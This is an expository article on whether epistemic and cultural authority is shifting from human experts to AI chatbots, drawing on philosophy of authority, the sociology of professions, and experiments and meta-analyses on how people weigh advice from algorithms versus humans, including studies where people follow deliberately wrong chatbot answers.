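# The shift of epistemic and cultural authority from human experts to AI systems

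## What it means for authority to move from experts to AI

Nobody works out most of what they believe alone. People take their views about illness largely from doctors, about the past from historians, about which books deserve reading from critics and teachers, and often about right conduct from clergy. Since chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, people have asked AI systems the same questions. If people come to give the answers the weight they used to give human experts' answers, then authority has moved from experts to AI. Epistemic authority concerns what to believe, while cultural authority also concerns what counts as real, good or respectable. Whether either has moved depends partly on the facts and partly on what we call authority.

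A woman has had a sore throat for five days. Her doctor finds it mildly red and tells her she has a virus and doesn't need an antibiotic. That evening she describes her symptoms to a chatbot and reads in its reply that a bacterial infection is more likely and that an antibiotic would help.

So far she has only used the chatbot. Usage figures record only that she typed a question, so they would be the same if she had asked out of boredom and closed the window before reading the whole answer.

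Suppose a woman tells a pollster that she trusts her doctor a great deal and chatbots not very much. Her answer may be a poor guide to what she does. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, Baril explains that Zagzebski divides trust into a belief that something will lead to the truth, a trusting feeling, and conduct that treats it as if it will. Zagzebski was writing about people's trust in their own faculties, but the division also fits trust in chatbots, and an answer to a pollster covers at most the belief and the feeling.

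She relies on the chatbot if she acts on its answer, for example by asking a walk-in clinic for antibiotics. She may do this even if she thinks the answer is probably wrong, because she thinks a week of pills is little trouble and would help if the answer turned out to be right.

A patient defers to a chatbot if she comes to believe that her infection is bacterial because the chatbot said so, even though her doctor told her otherwise. If the chatbot had described a sign she could check in the mirror, and she had looked and found it, she would have changed her mind because of the evidence and would not have been deferring.

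A patient treats the chatbot as the standard if she concludes that her doctor is not much good because the diagnosis didn't match the chatbot's. From then on she checks each diagnosis against the chatbot, and it no longer occurs to her to ask the doctor whether the chatbot is right.

People do not move through these in a fixed order. Drivers rely on satellite navigation every day without having decided whether it is trustworthy, and many people say they trust a newspaper they never read.

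### Epistemic authority and preemption

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wanted to explain how it can be rational to do what somebody else says when one could decide for oneself. A climber, for example, may be more likely to get down a mountain alive by following a guide's orders than by reading the snow himself. For Raz, that is the normal way to show that the guide has authority over the climber, a principle he called the normal justification thesis. If the climber obeys because the guide judges snow better than he does, it makes little sense to weigh an order alongside his own hunch about the snow. Raz's preemption thesis is that the order replaces the hunch.

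Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends both ideas from action to belief. She holds that when an authority believes some statement p, this gives a person a reason to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". She offers two justifications for treating someone as an authority in this way, both based on the person's own conscientious judgment. The person may judge that believing what the authority believes is more likely to lead them to a true belief than trying to figure the matter out themselves, or that it is more likely to give them a belief that survives their own later reflection. The second justification matters most in morals and religion, where no lab test can show who was right.

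A simple example shows the appeal of preemption. Suppose a doctor answers 90 out of a hundred yes-or-no questions correctly, a patient answers 60 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the doctor will be right on about 36 of those. The patient will get 90 right if she always follows the doctor, but only about 75 if she trusts her own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

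In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls this kind of reasoning the track-record argument and considers whether it applies to AI systems. He prefers a "total evidence" view, on which a user weighs the system's output together with her own reasons. The weak point in the arithmetic is the phrase "no particular clue". The woman with the sore throat may know that her daughter had a confirmed streptococcal infection last week but have forgotten to mention it, and the doctor's 90 out of 100 doesn't take that into account.

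Zagzebski adds a condition that Baril describes as content-independence, meaning that if the authority had believed the opposite, the follower would have had reason to believe the opposite too. By this test, the woman did not defer to the chatbot if she wanted antibiotics all along, went to it for support, and would have ignored a reply that told her to rest.

An epistemic authority, in the loose sense, is a source whose word a person takes as a reason to believe something, instead of working it out alone. Lange borrows a stricter definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger: the person must believe that the source is in a much better position to know, and the belief must be true. The looser sense is more workable because surveys and most experiments on advice record how people treat a source, not whether it deserves its standing. A quack whose patients believe him is an authority in this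 sense. A machine may be one too. Baril notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, though philosophers dispute whether an AI system can be one in any fuller sense.

### Cultural authority

Doctors have long held power as a profession, beyond the deference they receive from individual patients. In *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), the sociologist Paul Starr traced how a divided and poorly regarded trade became a sovereign profession. Wailoo, Jost and Schlesinger (2004), in *Professional Sovereignty in a Changing Health Care System*, stress that Starr's subject was the accumulation of professional power, not the merit of medical ideas.

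Starr distinguished social authority, the capacity to direct what other people do, from cultural authority, the power to get others to accept one's definitions of reality and judgments of worth. A doctor exercises social authority by telling a nurse to change a dressing, while a profession exercises cultural authority by persuading the public to regard heavy drinking as a disease. In research on recorded talk, *Conversation analysis and power* similarly separates authority over knowledge, such as a doctor's right to make a diagnosis, from authority over action. The chatbot's reply to the woman claimed both kinds of authority, since it contained a diagnosis and a treatment. Starr also thought that cultural authority could rest in objects such as scripture, dictionaries and the law, so the concept could apply to software.

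In the consulting room, this authority is strongest over what the doctor sees. *Online Commentary in Primary Care and Emergency Room Settings* is a study of doctors who describe their findings aloud during an examination. It draws on Starr's concept and cites research by the sociologist Anssi Peräkylä, in which patients sometimes disagreed with a diagnosis but never contradicted the evidence that the doctor described. The woman may doubt that she has a virus, but she is unlikely to say that her throat is redder than the doctor thinks. A chatbot that can interpret a photograph of her throat would give her grounds to say so.

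Medicine gained its authority quite late, and partly through successes that anyone could follow in a newspaper. In *Biomedicine and Its Cultural Authority*, Davis (2016) describes how a rabid dog bit several boys in Newark, New Jersey, in 1885. Donors paid to send four of them to Paris for Louis Pasteur's new vaccine, and none developed rabies. Within a year, clinics in the United States were giving the shots. Davis also describes how the patient's own report of symptoms "counted for less and less" as doctors took up new tools, from the thermometer to the X-ray. Authority in medicine has therefore already shifted once from patients toward instruments. Doctors gained from that shift because they mostly held and read the instruments, whereas patients use chatbots themselves and companies run them.

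Something can be familiar to the public and still have little cultural authority. *Vitalism in contemporary chiropractic* describes chiropractic as fairly well known but low in cultural authority, which it attributes to practitioners who keep to a discredited theory of disease. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could also have little cultural authority.

In literature, music and painting, no outcome shows everyone at once that a critic was right. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in the essays collected in *The Field of Cultural Production* (1993) that a work's worth depends partly on a shared belief in it, which critics, publishers, dealers, prize juries, academies and schools produce. He called this process consecration. A jury can consecrate a novelist because people in the literary world already recognise the jury, and those people gained their own recognition from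 others who had it. Bourdieu called the resulting prestige symbolic capital. Those who hold it also compete over who has the right to consecrate and who may call themselves a writer or an artist.

Wealth can buy consecration only indirectly, usually through institutions that seem not to care about money. A publisher can pay for advertising, and a rich patron can endow a prize, but praise loses most of its value when people know it was paid for. Among writers who write mainly for other writers, quick commercial success can even count against a book. It is easier to turn authority into wealth. The doctors Starr describes used the public's acceptance of their judgment to gain high incomes and political influence.

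### Three tests for a real shift

Rising use of chatbots is not enough to show that authority has moved. Stronger evidence would take one of these forms:

- A human source loses weight. People consult the doctor less often, or the doctor's opinion changes their minds less than it used to.
- People side with the AI when it and the human source disagree.
- The AI's verdict becomes the yardstick, so that people judge the human source by how well it matches.

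A loss of expert authority is hard to establish. In *Medical Authority*, Weisz (2019) lists five meanings of the phrase, including authority over patients, over what counts as a disease, and over who may practise. He reports a general scholarly view that medical authority, especially over patients, has been declining since the 1960s and 1970s, so a fall in deference to doctors after 2022 could be part of a trend that began long before chatbots. He also finds that many social scientists no longer see authority as a fixed stock that passes from doctors to someone else. A patient can start listening to a chatbot and still listen to her doctor as much as before. Doctors could also lose authority over diagnosis while keeping full control over who may practise.

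It is easier to tell whether people treat experts or AI as the authority when the two disagree. If a doctor and a chatbot both tell a patient she has a virus, an observer can't tell which one she believed. If their diagnoses conflict, she has to choose between them or look for a third opinion, and either response is evidence of how much she trusts them. Her response may depend on the stakes, since someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a sore throat may still defer to a surgeon about a tumour.

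The yardstick test is the hardest to meet because it usually takes institutions, not only individuals. Developers of diagnostic software have usually scored it against specialists' judgment. That relation would be reversed if a hospital began scoring its specialists against the software and blamed every mismatch on the specialist. People also fight over standards of competence where no AI is involved. *More Than a Role Dispute* examines the conflict in England over physician associates, who do some of the work of doctors without a medical degree. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, bases legitimacy on what is distinctive about being a doctor. The General Medical Council bases it on regulation and oversight, and the associates' own union bases it on their demonstrated contribution and safe supervised practice. The parties disagree about who should do which tasks and, more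 fundamentally, about what would show that someone does them properly, and winning the second argument goes a long way toward winning the first.

### Where a controller can intervene

A chatbot's controller, meaning the company, owner or government that decides how the system is trained and instructed, can change what users read at several stages. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. What they include and filter out affects which facts and opinions the model presents as generally accepted. They then train it further on feedback. Human raters, or other AI models working from written rules, score its answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This lets a controller influence how confident the chatbot sounds, which sources it favours, and how readily it tells people with sore throats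 to see a doctor. Users cannot see this training, and they normally cannot see the system prompt either, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's question. Retraining a model takes time and a great deal of computing power, but a controller can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the new wording can affect every conversation that starts afterwards.

If the power to define what is true or respectable passes to AI systems or the few who control them, people could keep everything they own and still lose much of their say over what is worth having and how their resources should be used. This possibility matters because some arguments about the long-run future assume that people who keep their resources also keep their influence. The strategy-stealing assumption does the same, holding that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence has a counterpart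 that a similarly sized group of humans could use to gain as much.

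## Experiments that compare advice from algorithms with advice from people

Psychologists usually measure how far people follow advice with a short procedure called the judge-advisor system. A participant makes an estimate, such as the number of sweets in a jar. The experimenter shows her an adviser's estimate, and she then gives a final answer, often with a small prize for accuracy. Her weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she moved:

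weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first guesses 100, reads the advice 140 and settles on 118, she has moved 18 of a possible 40, so her weight on advice is 0.45. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, describe the final answer as a weighted average of the first guess and the advice, here 0.45 × 140 + 0.55 × 100. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 means that she dropped her own estimate, which is what preemption would look like in a laboratory. A few people move away from the advice or overshoot it, so their weights fall below 0 or above 1. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) puts such cases at perhaps less than 5%.

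The weight alone doesn't show whether a participant moved out of deference or for another reason. She may move toward 140 because she looks at the jar again and decides that 100 was too low. Experimenters therefore often give two groups the same number and change only its stated source, telling one group that it came from a person and the other that it came from an algorithm. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups' average weights is then due to the stated source.

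People give too little weight to advice from almost everyone. When the adviser is another randomly chosen person, a participant will generally do best to move halfway toward the advice, a weight of 0.5, because the two people's errors partly cancel. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* reports that a 2006 review found typical weights of 0.2 to 0.3, and that a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues found an average of 0.39. The meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality.

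Telling people how good an adviser is doesn't solve the problem. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) reports two experiments in which 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers that differed in skill and confidence. Participants fell furthest short of the best possible use of advice when the adviser was excellent. The researchers liken their thinking to admitting that the adviser knows more on average, but not in this particular case. Under preemption, people shouldn't reason this way, though Lange's total-evidence view allows it. Such reasoning is sometimes correct, but these participants used it too often.

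People discount all advice, so someone who makes little use of a computer's advice may treat her colleagues' advice the same way. Her response to the computer's advice alone does not show that she distrusts computers.

### Aversion and appreciation

The belief that people distrust algorithms began with a dispute in clinical psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human predictions of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations with predictions from statistical formulas, and found that the formulas did better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) also cites a 2000 review of 136 studies on health and behaviour, in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Many clinicians rejected Meehl's conclusion, and stories about their hostility circulated for decades before researchers ran many experiments on it.

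Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people abandon an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants later performed. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the true results, a second watched the model's predictions instead, a third saw both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own next ten predictions or on the model's.

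The model was more accurate in all five of their studies. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90% to 97% larger in a task where they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. People who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them saw it do better. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had watched it. People's confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own larger errors. Participants who had watched the model were also less likely to choose it when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so vanity cannot be the whole explanation.

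Later writers often cited the paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that participants who had not seen the model err either preferred it or were indifferent. To test the effect of the source label, they asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People told that the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for people told that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

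The gap persisted when participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also showed the dating task to 119 researchers, many of whom presumably knew the literature on algorithm aversion. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would rely more on human advice. The "algorithm" in these three tasks only averaged other people's guesses, so the advice could accurately be described as coming from either an algorithm or people.

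The preference for algorithms shrank under two conditions:

- **The participant's own judgment was the alternative.** In the airline task, 88% of people let their bonus depend on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did.
- **The participant was a professional forecaster of sorts.** Seventy people who worked in American national security gave little weight to advice from either source, while 301 online participants gave more weight to the algorithm. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the amateurs'.

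Rebholz (2023) modelled the same contrast between lay people and experts statistically and likewise found that experts did not discriminate between human and algorithmic advice. Even the people who favoured the algorithm made too little use of it. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's figure drew on estimates from 314 people. It would have been sensible to adopt the figure outright, but participants gave it an average weight of 0.34.

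The two papers could be reconciled if people appreciate algorithms until they see one fail, but two preregistered experiments presented in 2026 did not support this explanation. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues gave participants feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect. They expected this to cause aversion, but participants still gave identical advice more weight when they believed that an algorithm had produced it or helped to produce it. The results may differ from those of Dietvorst and colleagues because that study made people commit to one source for every remaining prediction, whereas participants in a judge-advisor system can move their own estimates part of the way towards the advice.

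### What the meta-analyses found

By 2025 several teams had pooled hundreds of comparisons between AI and people. Many of the underlying studies asked participants how much they trusted a decision, how fair it seemed, or whether they would use a service, rather than measuring how much weight they gave to advice. Meta-analyses convert these different measures into a common unit, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. In the results below, a positive d means participants favoured AI over humans, and a negative d means the reverse.

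Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue, in what they call the capability–personalization framework, that people choosing between an AI system and a person consider whether the AI is more capable and whether the decision has to fit the individual. People favour AI when they see it as more capable and personal treatment as unnecessary (d = 0.27), and favour humans in all other settings (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) illustrates the framework with stock forecasts, for which people readily turn to AI, and skin cancer, for which patients often want a doctor even if software reads the images more accurately. These patients feel that a medical decision should take account of their own circumstances.

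These effects are smaller than the words "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Suppose we pick one person at random from those who judged an AI system and one from those who judged a human. If the groups did not differ, the person who judged the AI would give the more favourable score half the time. With d = 0.27, this happens about 58% of the time, and with d = −0.50, about 36% of the time. These percentages come from the formula Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and assume that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

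The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives some reason to think that AI's perceived capability and the need for personal treatment both affect whether people favour AI. After removing eight outliers, the researchers found d = −0.43 where AI seemed capable but people wanted personal treatment, and d = −0.47 where personal treatment was unnecessary but AI seemed less capable. Thirteen coders also rated how analytical and how emotional the settings were. When the researchers replaced either condition with one of these ratings, they could no longer predict when people would favour AI.

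The account is much worse at predicting the result of a single study. Even without the outliers, the 80% prediction interval for the settings most favourable to AI ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new experiment in such a setting could easily find mild aversion.

Two other teams found a small average preference for humans that has weakened over time. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average effect of d = −0.21. Aversion to AI was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. It declined over time, especially in judgments of competence, and approached zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in studies with more realistic conditions, so the researchers suspect that study methods produce part of it.

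Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, put the average at −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to −0.08. Individual results ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, so the average describes few of them well. With other features of the studies held constant, acceptance rose by about 0.02 standard deviations with each year of publication. It was lower for tasks that involved moral judgment or private information, and lower for AI that acted on its own than for AI that only gave advice. It was higher when participants were rewarded for accuracy.

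Perceived capability had the largest effect in their model, raising acceptance by 0.475. But only 21 of their 287 effect sizes came from comparisons in which people saw the AI as more capable than a human. The small average reluctance therefore mostly concerns systems that participants had no particular reason to think superior.

| Meta-analysis | Effect sizes | Participants | Average d | Chance that a score for AI beats a score for a human |
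|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues: AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 442 in all | 82,078 in all | 0.27 | 58% |
| Qin and colleagues: other settings | (same pool) | (same pool) | −0.50 | 36% |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 | 44% |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 | 46% |

The averages disagree less than they seem to. Qin and colleagues split their studies into four groups by capability and personalization before averaging, and three of the four averages favor humans. Weighting the four by their number of effect sizes gives an overall average between about −0.2 and −0.3, depending on where one draws the lines between the groups. This crude estimate is close to the result of Zehnle and colleagues.

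Some of the remaining gap probably comes from which studies each team included. Li and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed work from the better-ranked half of journals and conferences. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists unpublished papers as well. Its studies cover job interviews, robot waiters, self-driving cars and news articles, and people are unlikely to have the same attitude toward all of these.

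Some findings also contradict each other. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. Both findings rest on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways, so neither isolates the effect of a physical body on how people regard a machine.

The evidence also conflicts on how people's attitudes to AI relate to their behaviour. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 943 effect sizes from 281,954 respondents, mostly about customers dealing with robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers tended to rate the machines lower than human staff but chose them, or bought from them, just as readily. In the full model of Li and colleagues, by contrast, people's behaviour was less favourable to AI than their attitudes were.

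The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people were more willing to adopt a health plan when a human recommended it, but rated an AI's plan just as highly when they did not have to act on it. The preference for human advice weakened when the decision felt remote, such as when it had little personal relevance.

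That last result may explain part of the conflict, because a customer who buys from a chatbot usually risks less than someone who adopts a health plan. The result also means that experiments that ask people to rate advice for an imaginary stranger will tend to understate how much they want human advice for themselves.

### The same advice under another label

Readers may recognise a chatbot's written advice by its style. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the style of advice separately from the label naming its source. They wrote three versions of advice on each of eight money problems, all with the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation. The first was neutral and analytical, like an AI assistant's advice, the second set out principles like a certified financial planner, and the third drew on personal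 experience like a post on an online forum. Each of 285 American adults rated four pieces of advice, with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels.

The planner's style scored higher than the AI style on nine of ten questions, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations, and on eight when the texts had no label. Correct labels added little. False labels had a larger effect. The same AI-style text scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality under a planner's label than with no label, and its rating for how well it fitted the situation rose by the same amount. Changing the label on planner-style text made comparatively little difference.

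In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, a companion paper on the same experiment, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) report that the expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable, while style affected a wider range of judgments. Style is easy to copy, which affects who can gain authority. The researchers themselves produced the planner's versions by reworking text in the AI style. Whoever controls a chatbot could train it to write like the planner and gain much of the advantage without claiming any credential. The experiment is limited, though, because participants judged advice to somebody else and had no money at stake.

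Labels can also change how carefully people check an argument. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy such as an appeal to tradition. Participants saw the same comments, either unlabeled or labeled as written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. They rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5.

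Sound comments scored about the same under every label. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when people believed a human had written them, 2.53 when they believed an AI had, and 2.40 with no label. The human label therefore made readers more lenient, while the AI label did not make them unusually harsh. People in the two conditions that gave a human most of the credit also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits the researchers' view that they were checking less.

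This is hard to reconcile with Darrah and colleagues' finding that people gave extra weight to advice from algorithms. The tasks differ in what participants can check. Someone estimating a quantity can judge the advice by little except the adviser's presumed skill with numbers, which people tend to attribute to algorithms. Someone reading an argument can examine all of it, and the label affects how closely she does so. Chatbots give both kinds of advice, often in the same reply.

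### Experts and newer systems

Much of the best evidence for algorithm appreciation comes from experiments that compare an algorithm with ordinary people. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the human advisers were other participants or forecasters in an open tournament. A person who trusts an algorithm more than a stranger's guess about a man's weight may still trust her doctor more than the algorithm.

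The results depend heavily on which human the AI is compared with. In the data behind the average of −0.21, about four-fifths of the effect sizes come from comparisons with a human expert, and these account for the aversion. When the human is not an expert, people respond to the AI and the human about equally. The algorithm's advantage over a stranger is therefore not evidence that professionals have lost standing. Most of these studies also do not ask participants whom they believe when an expert and an AI disagree, which would be a more direct test of a shift in authority.

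Professionals' acceptance of AI advice can depend on what the AI recommends. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports four studies of experts who assess investments. When the AI recommended against an investment, their evaluations moved toward its view, but when it recommended investing, they did not move significantly. The experts showed no such asymmetry toward human advice. They thought that the AI could apply explicit criteria, and failing those was enough to reject a proposal. They doubted that it could judge the less tangible qualities a good investment also needs, so a favourable recommendation prompted them to examine those qualities themselves. An AI system in this position has something like a veto over bad proposals but cannot get good ones approved. Measuring only the average weight that experts give its advice would hide this difference.

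The systems in most of this research were also far weaker than current chatbots. The algorithms were often simple formulas, averages of human guesses, or imaginary systems that participants only read about. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists no articles from after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Li and colleagues classed only 37 of their 287 effect sizes as concerning general-purpose AI, and only 7 came from real-world settings. They found that people accepted general-purpose systems more readily than specialised ones.

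Newer systems could change both judgments in the capability–personalization account. People have more reason to think these systems capable, and a chatbot that asks about a user's circumstances may seem to treat her as an individual, which older algorithms rarely did. If so, people could start to appreciate algorithmic advice in settings where they used to be averse to it, even if what they want from an adviser hasn't changed. The decline in aversion over time is consistent with this explanation, but it could also come from familiarity, and the meta-analyses cannot separate the two.

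Researchers also tended to supply good advice, so following it usually improved participants' estimates. Participants who moved toward 163 pounds because they were told an algorithm had produced the figure ended up closer to the man's true weight. The experiment did not test whether they would have moved as far toward an inaccurate figure such as 220.

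## Experiments in which people follow wrong AI answers

To tell people who check advice from people who copy it, an experimenter has to supply some wrong answers, because both groups give the same answer when the advice is good. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Each participant worked through seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

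Participants with AI access could choose whether to chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had given the model hidden instructions, similar to a system prompt. It gave the right answer on a randomly chosen set of puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, always with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% on average against 65%, and those who happened to receive more wrong answers from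 it were not significantly less confident than the rest.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when a person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as a long division, and stays in charge of the rest. Surrender also differs from Zagzebski's preemption, though an onlooker could easily confuse the two. Preemption rests on a conscientious judgment that the source is more likely to be right, which someone who surrenders may never have considered.

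Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw says what is new is that a chatbot answers questions on almost anything at any hour and seldom shows doubt, whereas a human expert knows one field and isn't always available.

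Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers in 79.8% of consultations, but this probably overstates how often they gave up their own judgment. The wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so a participant may have settled on 10 cents before she opened the chat. The fall in accuracy is a better guide. It was 14.3 points across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, and participants consulted it on 52.8% of these. If having the chatbot made no difference on the other puzzles, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the ones where they consulted it. So of the roughly 80 times in 100 that people followed the wrong answer, they would otherwise have been right only about 27 times.

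Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and found that when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer in 73.2% of cases. Participants rejected the answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Each participant did one puzzle without AI, and the deadline cut accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. The deadline didn't reliably change how well people told the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, but it left them less time to work out an alternative. In the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases.

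In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. This group still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% among participants without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious of the chatbot overall.

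Because participants got the pay and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback separately. Students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser. In each of the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's correct answer. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had been right persuaded 67% and the one that had been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

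Outside the laboratory, feedback is often missing or misleading. A viral sore throat clears up within days with or without antibiotics, so someone who took them on a chatbot's advice may well conclude that the chatbot was right.

Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who did better on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to. Participants filled in these questionnaires after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected how much trust they reported. In the second experiment, 170 people opened the chat at most once, and they were about as accurate as people without AI. They trusted AI less than the regular users did, but they scored no higher on the intelligence test.

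### How accurate the AI has to be

Participants gained more from right answers than they lost from wrong ones, so a chatbot can be wrong quite often and still be worth having. If it is right with probability p, the first experiment implies that having it changes a person's expected accuracy, in percentage points, by

25.2p − 14.3(1 − p)

Access to the chatbot improves people's average score when the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time (14.3/39.5). In their abstract, Shaw and Nave round the gain from right answers to 25 points and the loss from wrong ones to 15, which puts the break-even point at 37.5%. Their chatbot was right about half the time, and people who had it scored about five points higher overall than people who worked alone.

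The same calculation for the third experiment gives quite different results with and without pay and feedback:

| Shaw and Nave's participants | Accuracy alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

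People who copied every answer would benefit from the chatbot only if it was more accurate than they were alone. Participants actually began to benefit when its accuracy was about ten points below their own, partly because they rejected more wrong answers than right ones. They may also have asked mainly about puzzles they would have got wrong anyway. When participants were paid and given feedback, they did so well alone that a chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped them.

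The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the mistakes the chatbot causes are three times as harmful as the ones it prevents, the break-even point in the first experiment rises from 36% to 63%. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's errors fall at random, as they did in the experiment. Real chatbots are more reliable on some questions than on others, and a user who doesn't know enough to answer a question often won't notice a bad answer to it. People who work alone also make different mistakes and can correct one another. If they all ask the same system, they may all make the same mistake, and no individual user can see that this is happening.

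The calculation also leaves out lost skill. Shaw and Nave cite a study of doctors who became worse at unaided endoscopy after relying on AI. As a person's own accuracy falls, so does her break-even point, and the chatbot then looks more useful partly because she has become worse at the task. Finally, the baseline is a person working alone. If a patient could ask a good doctor instead, the chatbot would have to do better than the doctor.

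### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

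In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with prewritten wrong answers, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. In the next experiment, the chatbot raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

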